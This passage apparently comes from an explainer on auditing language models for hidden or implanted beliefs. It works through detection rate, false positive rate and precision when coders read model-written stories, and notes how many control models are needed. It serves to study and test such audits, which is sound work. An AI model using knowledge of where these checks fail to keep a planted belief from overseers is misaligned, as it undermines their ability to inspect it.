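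Suppose the coders say yes for 16 of the 20 copies with the belief and 6 of the 20 without it. The reading then detects 80 per cent of real cases and has a false positive rate of 30 per cent. Since half of the copies have the belief, 16 of the 22 positive results are correct, or 73 per cent. But a researcher who searches thousands of stories for unknown beliefs will probably test for many that the model doesn't hold. If the model holds one in ten of them, testing 100 candidates at the same rates would give 8 correct positives and 27 false ones, so only 23 per cent of the positive results would be correct. This kind of search therefore needs a low false positive rate, and researchers need many control models to show that the rate is low. Even if the coders made no false positives in 20 controls, the true rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent.
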